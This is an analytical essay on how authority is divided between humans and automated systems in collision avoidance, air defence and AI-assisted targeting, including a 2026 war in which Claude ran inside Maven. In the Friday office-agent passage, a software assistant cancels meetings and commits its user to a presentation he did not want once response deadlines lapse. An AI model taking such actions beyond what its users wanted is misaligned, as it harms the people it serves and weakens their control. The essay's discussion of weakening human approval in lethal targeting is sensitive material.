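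Peng and colleagues assume that each member gives calibrated probabilities. An officer is calibrated if 75% of the tracks they rate 75% likely to be hostile are hostile, and likewise for every other rating. Working alone, each member calls a track hostile if the rating is above 50%. A combining rule takes the two ratings and returns "hostile" or "harmless". They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate member in every situation where both are calibrated. That is a much lower standard than beating the better member. According to the theorem, every reliable rule follows the same member on every track, except where the other member is completely certain.

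The table applies the method of their proof to 18 invented tracks.

| Number of tracks | Truth | Officer's rating | Software's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Harmless | 75% | 33% |
| 6 | Hostile | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | Hostile | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | Harmless | 33% | 75% |
| 6 | Hostile | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | Hostile | 33% | 100% |

Both members are calibrated (33% stands for one third). For instance, the officer rates eight tracks 75% likely to be hostile, and six of them are. Alone, each member is right on 15 tracks and wrong on three. If the team follows whichever rating is further from 50%, it gets all the hostile tracks right but calls all four harmless ones hostile, because 75% is further from 50% than 33% is. The team is then right on 14 tracks, one fewer than either member alone. Averaging the two ratings gives the same 14 correct calls.

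The rule fails because the officer's calibration is measured over all tracks, and the officer may be right less often on those where the software disagrees. The officer's 75% rating is correct on six tracks out of eight, but it is wrong on every track the software rates at 33%.

Certainty is the exception, because nothing the other member believes can change a calibrated rating of 0% or 100%. If the officer decides every track except those where the software is certain, the team gets 16 of the 18 right, more than either member alone. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a workable division of authority, in which one member decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A rating of 95% would not be enough, since it may be badly wrong on the tracks where the members disagree. A rating of 100% would not be enough either if the software is sometimes wrong when it gives that rating, because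 the software is then not calibrated.

The team could also avoid this problem by using records of both members' past ratings. In the table, a track that gets 75% from one member and 33% from the other is always harmless. A team that had learned this could classify all 18 tracks correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees need either this kind of joint data or independent judgements, and nobody can assume that a human and a machine judge independently. The joint data would also have to come from conditions like those in which the team will fight.

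The theorem covers yes-or-no classifications by a fixed rule, and it counts every error equally. Peng and colleagues leave open whether it holds when one kind of error is more serious than the other, as is usually the case in air defence. For squared error, which measures how far a stated probability is from the truth, averaging the ratings is never worse than the less accurate member. The theorem shows that a bad case exists for each rule, but not that bad cases are common, so a team might follow the more confident member for years without meeting one.

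The veto in the earlier example mostly avoids the problem because the team follows the officer when the officer answers in time and the machine otherwise, regardless of confidence. The team's expected cost therefore lies between the officer's and the machine's, but only if the officer's late answers are spread evenly over easy and hard tracks. If they fall mainly on tracks that the machine misjudges, the team can again do worse than either member.

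### Unknown error rates and an enemy who adapts

Planners rarely have the error rates this calculation requires, which must come from conditions like those of the coming fight. On the quiet watch with equal costs, the veto becomes better than approval if the share of harmless tracks the machine wrongly engages falls from 5% to below about 1.9%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, testers would have to run about 150 independent, realistic harmless tracks with no wrong engagements. If there were one, they would need about 240 tracks.

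Past operations may not fill the gap. Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues wrote in *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) that recent AI advances relevant to the Pentagon had largely been in fields where a human was in or on the loop. Records from such systems show how the human and machine performed together. They can show how the machine would have performed alone only if someone also logged every recommendation it made and later determined whether each was correct.

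The base rate is just as uncertain. The watch on USS Stark badly underestimated the chance of an attack. A crew that didn't notice the change from the quiet watch to the raid would keep the approval rule, and its expected cost per track would rise from 1.1 to 6.8.

An enemy can also change the inputs on purpose. The calculation treats p, f and the error rates as fixed, but an attacker who knows which arrangement the battery uses will choose them to exploit its weakness. Approval is vulnerable to saturation. If the attacker sends enough decoys to lower f from 0.9 to 0.4 in the raid, and half the tracks are still hostile, the expected cost of approval rises from 6.8 to 30.8 and that of the veto from 2.3 to 3.8. The veto is more vulnerable to deception of the software. If the attacker makes missiles look like ordinary traffic and cuts the machine's detection rate to 50%, the expected cost of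 the veto is 4.6 at f = 0.9 and 17.3 at f = 0.4. This is still lower than the expected cost of approval, but only because the example assumes that the disguise doesn't fool the officer.

### Errors that coincide

In the examples so far, the officer's judgement replaces the machine's. Often, though, the officer can only accept or refuse a launch that the software proposes, so the battery fires on an airliner only if both are wrong. This gives less protection the more often they make the same mistakes.

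On the quiet watch at f = 0.9, this kind of approval has an expected cost of 0.39 per track if the officer's and the software's errors are independent. If every track that misleads the officer also misleads the software, the expected cost triples to 1.17, slightly higher than the 1.14 for an officer who decides alone.

The officer and the software are likely to err together when equipment they both rely on fails, as USS Gettysburg's identification system did. A planner who multiplied a 5% software error rate by a 1% human error rate would expect one wrong engagement per 2,000 harmless tracks, but the rate would be one in 100 if all the officer's errors coincided with the software's.

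Software errors can coincide with one another too. If a hundred batteries run the same program, a fault may cause all of them to make the same mistake in the same hour, whereas a hundred officers would probably make different mistakes at different times. Even when the expected cost is the same, a commander may prefer the scattered losses because the fleet could survive them. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a limit on the worst loss in a single day would be one way to express this preference.

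### Costs that resist a number

Setting both costs at 100 implies a moral judgement that a miss and a wrong engagement are equally bad. The costs could instead reflect lives lost. If a miss typically killed 37 people, as on Stark, and a wrong engagement killed 290, as on Iran Air Flight 655, a wrong engagement would be nearly eight times as costly. With the machine's original error rates, the veto would then be better only if more than about 29% of tracks were hostile, compared with 5% when the costs were equal.

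Many people would reject that count, for different reasons. Some think killing civilians is worse than failing to save sailors who accepted the risk. Others think a commander owes more to the crew than to strangers. The count also leaves out who is responsible for a death, which may matter to the bereaved as much as the error rate does. Shooting down an airliner could start a war, and nobody can put a reliable figure on that either.

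Planners can use the calculation without agreeing on how bad each error is. They can start with a proposed arrangement and work out which ratio would justify it. On the quiet watch, choosing the veto over approval makes sense only if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong engagement. Planners can ask a commander who wants the veto to defend that ratio, which is easier to discuss than the worth of a life.

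Some moral limits can't be expressed as a ratio. If someone believes that a machine must never make the final decision to kill a person, assigning such a killing a cost of 1,000 instead of 100 does not capture that belief, and a lower error rate would not change their mind. Legal limits on delegation also rule out some arrangements before anyone compares costs. Expected cost can then help to choose among the remaining arrangements and show how many more targets are missed because of the limit. In the raid at f = 0.9, requiring a person's approval for every launch adds an expected cost of 4.5 per track compared with the veto, or 4.5 more missed missiles per hundred tracks after subtracting the wrong engagements it prevents.

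## Rules for passing authority between human and machine

A crew can't compare expected losses while another aircraft is closing on it, so somebody has to turn the comparison into a simple rule beforehand. Aviation and software research offer four main kinds of rule. Under fixed priority, people know in advance whose order to follow when two conflict. Under last-moment authority, the machine takes over only when the person has almost no time left to act. Under limits on the human, the machine blocks or resists commands that would take an aircraft outside a safe range. Under a deadline, the person has a set time to answer, after which the machine decides.

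### Fixed priority and the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard the two planes died. Both aircraft had been at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. Both carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft and uses a recorded voice to tell pilots to climb or descend. If two equipped aircraft are on a collision course, their TCAS units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

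*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German federal investigators at BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At 21:34:56 UTC, the Boeing's TCAS issued a command to descend, and its crew began descending about two seconds later. The Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb, but its crew kept following the controller. In the cockpit transcript BFU published, one of them says, "It says 'climb'", and another says, "He is guiding us down". The controller repeated his order 14 seconds after first giving it, and the crew acknowledged it, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008).

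Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew told Zurich air traffic control that they were making a TCAS descent. With eight seconds left, the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a steeper climb, according to a second BFU table. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands.

Each aircraft had descended 1,110 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, they would have crossed about 1,110 feet apart. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, the gap would have been larger. So either the controller's order or the TCAS commands could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same source.

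The crews had no common rule on whether to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, or the air traffic controller when the two conflicted. The American pilot James Albright notes that US regulations put TCAS first, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global standards, did not cover the question. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which suggested that the controller came first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguous ICAO rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to adopt different procedures.

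There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that contradicted TCAS. Japanese investigators and the BFU both asked ICAO to give TCAS commands precedence over a controller's instructions, which ICAO did in November 2003, according to MiGFlug.

ICAO has good reasons to give TCAS priority over the controller. TCAS works even if the controller hasn't noticed the conflict, which was more likely at Zurich because managers had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. It also coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller could not see what TCAS had told either crew. But a controller may know about aircraft that TCAS can't detect, such as one with a broken transponder. ICAO's rule limits this disadvantage because it applies only while a collision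 threatens, after which the pilots return to the height the controller assigned.

The rule still relies on pilots to carry out the command. A crew may follow a calm human voice that gives a reason ("crossing traffic") over a recorded voice that gives none, so pilots need to practise obeying TCAS when the two conflict.

### Last-moment authority and Auto GCAS

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft itself for a few seconds, so it doesn't depend on the pilot's obedience. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues describe as a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or can't avoid it in time. The pilot may be disoriented, concentrating on something else or unconscious from a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics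 in which these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The software compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

A fixed minimum height would be a poor trigger for this, because a steep dive takes much more height to stop than a shallow one. If the pull-up follows part of a circle, the height lost in metres is roughly:

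height lost = v² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) × 9.8)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, γ is the angle of the dive and n is the pull in g. At 250 metres per second and 5 g, the aircraft loses about 210 metres pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 800 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive, not counting the height lost while rolling level. A 500-metre floor would therefore interrupt the 30-degree dive earlier than necessary and the 60-degree dive too late to recover.

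The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control based on the time left before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its developers had pilots dive towards the ground at many angles and found that they didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. They then set the software to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. Pilots who know where the ground is will normally have pulled up by then. Those who don't know have too little time left to react, since even drivers with only three seconds to take over a car needed 1.14 seconds on average.

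The developers of an automatic ground collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft aimed first to do no harm, so the software should act only when its action is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse. Their second aim was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and if needless pull-ups kept spoiling their manoeuvres, they might stop using the system and lose its protection.

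The pilot can override the pull-up and gets full control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground. Popular Science describes two pilots who had passed out over a Nevada test range. Both regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

Sources differ on how many aircraft and pilots automatic ground collision avoidance has saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (undated) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division still cited those figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

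These totals may leave out some F-22s. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saving three of them, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The F-22 also uses a simpler version of the system, with a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, which makes it harder to judge whether a crash was imminent.

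A count of saves doesn't show how often the software pulled up needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but this figure describes what the system should be able to do, not what it has done. Still, a dozen pilots survived who would probably have died without it, which is strong evidence that it works. Israel is buying it for its own F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two types of jet.

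Auto GCAS can fail together with the equipment that supplies its data. On 6 January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V without the system disappeared during a night mission. Its pilot had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against blaming the loss on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from that computer and can't act if the computer fails. The National Academies also raise the possibility that pilots will become complacent if they know the system will save them.

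### Limits on the human at Airbus and Boeing

Auto GCAS acts for seconds in a pilot's career, whereas limits on an airliner's controls apply throughout a flight. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, the limits are normally hard, meaning that the pilot cannot override them. With the flaps up, pulling the stick fully back produces at most 2.5 g, and the computers stop the nose from rising so far that the wings stall. Holding the stick fully to one side banks the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further.

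A pilot can override the Boeing 777's flight limits by using enough force on the controls. The control wheel becomes harder to turn beyond 35 degrees of bank, and the column becomes harder to pull near a stall.

The case for hard limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull up as hard as possible without judging how much the aircraft can bear, because the computers hold it close to its limit more precisely than a frightened person could. The case for letting pilots override the limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and a pilot about to hit the mountain would rather damage a wing than crash.

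That last argument has some basis in engineering. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to survive one and a half times its limit load, so an aircraft limited to 2.5 g should hold together briefly at 3.75 g. An airliner that pulls out of a 20-degree dive at 150 metres per second loses about 92 metres of height at 2.5 g and 50 metres at 3.75 g, by the earlier formula. A hard limit at 2.5 g prevents the pilot from saving those 42 metres, even in an emergency that requires it.

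In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over after an engine lost power and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. Supporters of overridable limits can point to the recovery, in which the crew pulled about 5 g and landed the damaged aircraft. But a hard limit on bank might have prevented the fall.

Hard limits are only as reliable as their sensors. In 2008 false angle-of-attack readings caused the flight computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice during cruise, injuring more than 100 people. MCAS on the 737 MAX had a similar weakness. The limits can also disappear when pilots most need them. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without stall protection. A pilot held the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

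If pilots can override a limit by force, they may override one that was right. Comparing the two makers' accident rates wouldn't show which danger is greater, because their fleets also differ in age, routes and crews. Pilots, however, are "adamant" about having final authority, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, which considers fitting airliners with a ground-avoidance system like the F-16's.

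### Deadlines and the one-shot handover

A priority rule applies only when two orders conflict, and a control limit only when there is a command to restrict, so neither covers a person who doesn't answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied that problem in an office in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, first published in 2002. Their project at the University of Southern California gave each researcher a software assistant, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation.

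In the first version, Friday either made a decision itself or passed it to the user, depending on what it had learned from the user's earlier answers. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and when the user didn't answer, colleagues who had turned up for meetings were left waiting too. The developers then added a time limit, so that Friday decided by itself if the user didn't respond within five minutes.

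This led to what Scerri and colleagues call dramatic failures. When the time limit ran out on one request, Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. When it ran out on another, Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. In a third case, Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rules ignored the nuisance to everyone else. Friday had often asked a person because it wasn't good at that kind of decision, but when the time limit ran out, it had to make the decision anyway.

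Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the software agent decides. A strategy can also include a D, an action that allows more time for the decision, such as telling the others that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. Human approval corresponds to H with no time limit, and full delegation corresponds to A. A human veto resembles HA, except that the machine has already chosen its action.

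To choose a strategy, they calculate its expected value. If the human has until time T and the machine then decides at once, the value is:

value = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (Q_M − W(T))

Q_H and Q_M are the values of the human's and the machine's decisions, and W(t) is the total loss from waiting until time t. p(t) is the probability density of the human answering at time t, and S(T) is the probability that the human has not answered by the deadline T. The first part of the formula covers cases where the human answers by the deadline, and the second covers cases where the human does not.

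Suppose a drone is following two trucks that take different roads, and it asks its operator which one to follow. Answers arrive at a rate of 1/20 per second, so the average answer would take 20 seconds. The operator's choice is worth 10 more than the drone's. Waiting gets more expensive as the trucks drive apart: after t seconds, each further second costs 0.02t. The drone should keep waiting as long as the likely benefit of one more second exceeds its cost:

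1/20 × 10 > 0.02t

The left side is 0.5, so waiting is worthwhile until t = 25 seconds. By then the operator has answered in 1 − e^(−25/20), or 71%, of cases. The table compares this deadline with others, with an immediate choice by the drone scored as zero.

| Deadline | Operator answers in time | Gain from better decisions | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, drone decides at once | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
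| 10 s | 39% | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 25 s | 71% | 7.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 60 s | 95% | 9.5 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Drone waits for as long as it takes | 100% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

With these numbers, a slower operator should get less time. If the operator took 40 seconds to answer on average, the likely benefit of each second would halve, and the best deadline would fall to 12.5 seconds. The operator would then answer in time in only 27% of cases. Extending the deadline to be fair to slow operators would lower the team's performance.

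The result also depends on how answer times vary. The example assumes that an answer is equally likely in every second, however long the drone has waited. With the lognormal times used earlier for the air-defence officer (a median of 20 seconds and a sigma of 0.6), very quick answers are rare and many arrive between 15 and 35 seconds. The best deadline is then about 35 seconds, by which time 82% of answers have arrived. Designers therefore need to record real operators' answer times and any failures to reply.

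The drone could also gain time by climbing until its camera covers both roads. Suppose that after 25 seconds the climb returns the penalty for waiting to its level 15 seconds earlier. The best deadline then moves to 40 seconds, and the climb is worthwhile if the penalty for a less detailed picture is below about 1.8. Office example 3, the meeting with 50 delays, shows the risk of gaining time in small steps. Scerri and colleagues' later software planned whole sequences in advance, so it could choose one longer delay.

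That software ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of decisions about when to ask, act or delay. Scerri and colleagues report that these decisions were consistently sensible. Users could also forbid particular actions, which would have stopped Friday from cancelling a meeting with the division director by mistake, as it once had. These rules were tested in an office, where such mistakes usually do little harm because people can rearrange a wrongly cancelled meeting.

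In air defence, waiting may do almost no harm until the response window closes, and enormous harm after that. Under the formula, it is then best to wait until the last moment when the machine can still act, provided that its action is better than doing nothing. Auto GCAS applies this rule when a pilot is about to hit the ground.

### Matching the rule to the task

| Rule | What triggers it | Who prevails | How control returns | How it fails |
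|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, as with TCAS | Two orders conflict | The source that ranks first | Pilots go back to the controller's instructions | That source is wrong, or one crew ignores it |
| Last-moment authority, as with Auto GCAS | A crash is less than a second from being unavoidable | The machine, unless the pilot overrides it | Once the aircraft is clear of the ground | Bad data, or a pilot who relies on it |
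| Hard limits, as at Airbus | A command exceeds the limit | The machine | When the command is back within the limit | False readings, or limits that vanish |
| Overridable limits, as at Boeing | A command exceeds the limit | A pilot who pushes hard enough | When the pilot eases off | The pilot overrides a correct limit |
| Deadline | No answer in time | The machine | With the next decision | The machine gets the cases it judges badly |

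Fixed priority suits tasks in which several people or machines must take compatible actions. Two ships that must shoot at different missiles face a problem similar to that of the crews over Überlingen. If the ships follow different plans, both could shoot at the same missile and leave the other untouched, even if each plan is sensible. Last-moment authority requires a reliable prediction of disaster and an automatic action that does little harm if the prediction is wrong.

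A hard limit is reasonable if a command is almost never right and dependable sensors can recognise it. If exceptions are plausible, a limit that the person can override is safer. Deadlines suit decisions that the person makes better than the machine but may not make in time. They work well only if the machine's own choice is acceptable.

The operator could also decide when to hand over authority. The National Academies call this adaptable automation, in contrast to adaptive automation, in which the system changes the division of work. They cite a review in which adaptable automation generally led to better performance and lower workload, though the evidence came from few studies. People can prepare for a change they have chosen. But an operator may be too busy to make the change, and an unconscious pilot can't make it.

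### Why choosing targets is different

The record of Auto GCAS is weak support for letting an air-defence battery fire by itself at the last moment. Alert pilots pull up before the software's trigger point, so almost everyone who reaches it is about to crash. But an airliner's crew have no reason to turn away if they don't know that a ship has mistaken them for an attacker, and Iran Air Flight 655 flew on until the missiles hit it. A continued approach is therefore much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile than a continued dive is that a pilot is unconscious.

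A needless pull-up spoils a manoeuvre, while a needless launch can kill everyone aboard an airliner. Under the expected-cost test, a ground-avoidance system can therefore act on weaker evidence than a missile battery can. Auto GCAS also protects the pilot it overrules, who wants to avoid the ground as much as its designers do, whereas the people a missile is fired at have no way to override the launch.

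An enemy who knows a rule can exploit it, a risk that doesn't arise when the only hazard is the ground. TCAS works because both aircraft report their true altitudes and accept coordinated commands, which an attacker would not do. Even a hard limit meant to protect civilians can be exploited. If Vincennes had been unable to fire at any aircraft transmitting an ordinary Mode III code, Flight 655 would have survived, but an attacking pilot could have transmitted the same code. If the captain had been able to override the limit, he might still have fired on Flight 655.

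Developers can also test ground avoidance realistically by having pilots dive repeatedly at real terrain. They can't test a battery against an enemy's next deception, so its error rate in war remains uncertain however many trials it passes.

A Phalanx defending a ship against a missile a mile away operates in conditions closest to those that suit Auto GCAS. The crew have five or six seconds, doing nothing may sink the ship, and few harmless objects fly at a warship as low and fast as a missile. A battery that has to tell bombers from airliners in crowded airspace is also short of time, but the other two conditions don't hold.

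## Decision authority in military rules and practice

A warship's crew facing an incoming missile and a staff planning air strikes may both feel that they have only seconds for each decision. The crew can't slow the missile, so the enemy has set their response window. But the staff can usually choose how many targets to hit tomorrow, and much of the pressure on them comes from the tempo their own commanders have chosen.

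Delay is more dangerous when defending a ship against a missile than when planning a strike on a fixed target. Near the end of the missile's flight, waiting one more second can mean losing the ship. A command bunker will probably still be there next week, so spending an extra hour checking it does little harm, and if nobody approves the strike, the sensible default is not to strike.

A fast tempo can still be worth having. Destroying missile launchers on the first morning of a war may mean fewer missiles fired that evening, and a mobile launcher can drive away while analysts study it. But not every target is this urgent. Suppose a headquarters has 30 mobile launchers and 300 fixed buildings to review, at ten minutes each. One team would need 55 hours for the whole list, but if it starts with the launchers, it can finish them in five hours without shortening the check on any building.

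### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

In the war between the United States and Iran earlier in 2026, American staffs used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps find and rank targets. The system ran Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. A commentary in War on the Rocks says the pace would have been inconceivable five years earlier. It repeats a "widely cited" figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours and converts it into about 86 seconds per targeting decision. It does not trace the figure to an official source.

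The average gap between strikes was 86 seconds. That equals the time spent on each decision only if a single team checked every target in turn, on the same day. By Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, the average number of targets under review is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. If every target got two hours of checking, about 83 would have been under review at once, which a large headquarters might manage. If only five teams did all the checking during those 24 hours, each target got about seven minutes. Planners may also have checked many fixed targets before the war. The strike rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these is closer to the truth.

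A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself (republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promised a network of AI agents that would deliver information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

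In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed speed when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

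These general policy statements don't show how long reviewers in the Iran war spent on a target or how many proposals they refused. An officer who approves everything is also "in the loop", so the claim could be accurate even if the checking was poor. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

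The Pentagon's doctrine points towards a smaller human role. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg's reporters later reviewed it. The guidance describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Instead of approving actions, the human would then have something like a veto, or less than that if they couldn't intervene in time. The guidance adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing.

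### The Minab school strike

A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and weeks later its revised targeting guidance appeared with new material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from a multi-year process, and Bloomberg could not tell whether the new guidance reflected lessons from the war.

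AI's part in the strike remains unknown. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay by the US policy group ARI, notes that Anthropic's model was reportedly used to generate targets against Iran, and that senators wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties. That makes AI involvement possible, but it doesn't connect the software to this target. Maven may have proposed the school, or it may have ranked a site that people had listed years earlier. The error could also have come from an old map or the weapon's guidance, with no AI involved.

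The remedy depends on which of these happened. A person might have noticed that the software had misread a recent photograph by looking at it for longer, but if the photograph was out of date, somebody would have had to consult a different source. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could do this, for instance by checking each target against public sites such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. Buildings don't move, so such a check would seldom use up any response window.

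Investigators also need records they can follow. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. The War on the Rocks commentary warns that nobody could do the same for a target if no one can trace how AI nominated it. To decide whether the software was to blame at Minab, investigators would have to know which source put the site on the list, when someone last checked it and what Maven showed the person who approved the strike.

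### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original text in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

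The directive leaves "appropriate" flexible. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force varies with the weapon, the setting and the function, and that such judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise it when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. In this sense, a captain exercises judgement by switching a Phalanx to automatic, although no one approves each shot.

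Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a ten-kilometre square of enemy territory for six hours and attack any radar of one type. If the drone has passed its tests and reviews, and the commander has good reason to think that only the enemy operates such radars there, the mission could satisfy the directive. A rule that required approval of each strike would forbid it. The drone would have to request approval over a communications link, and it could not attack once the enemy jammed that link.

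The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It allows such weapons under certain conditions. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding, but they approve the type of weapon, not each strike. Crew-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they engage objects and not people. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities and was one of the two researchers behind the nine-country aircraft survey, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. He called the 2023 update "not a major policy change".

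ARI credits the directive's safeguards on testing, interfaces and operator control, but objects that a force could comply with an operator who merely scanned a recommendation before authorising it, or with no human approval at all. This reading is accurate, although the second possibility is partly deliberate, to allow for weapons like the Phalanx.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

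The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That would not by itself require a person to approve each strike, because a commander can respect the chain of command and still delegate every shot in an area to a machine. The terms may also change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and wants the definitions updated.

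A contract dispute showed how much the policy permits. Anthropic wanted an assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, while Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon judged lawful. Since the directive allows fully autonomous weapons under certain conditions, the Pentagon could have followed it and still broken Anthropic's terms. Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Unlike a moral objection, this one would weaken if the technology improved.

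### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships, aircraft and vehicles, but commanders could waive it for operational need. It would exclude weapons that intercept incoming munitions, such as Trophy, an Israeli system that takes milliseconds to destroy a rocket fired at a tank.

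The number comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of a car. As ARI summarises them, people with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. ARI takes its upper bound from research on combat identification, in which position updates that arrived ten seconds late made identification much worse. But those soldiers were working from old positions, while an officer who waits five seconds in front of a live screen still sees current ones, so the research gives little guidance on how long a pause should be.

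A five-second pause would prevent software from firing at a vehicle immediately after classifying it, and an officer already watching the screen could stop an obvious mistake, such as a target marker on a friendly convoy. The pause would rarely be long enough for a full assessment. With the decision times used earlier for the air-defence officer (a median of 20 seconds and a sigma of 0.6), only about 1% of decisions take less than five seconds, and a pause long enough for 95% of them would have to last about 54 seconds. However, ARI presents five seconds as a minimum that commanders could raise.

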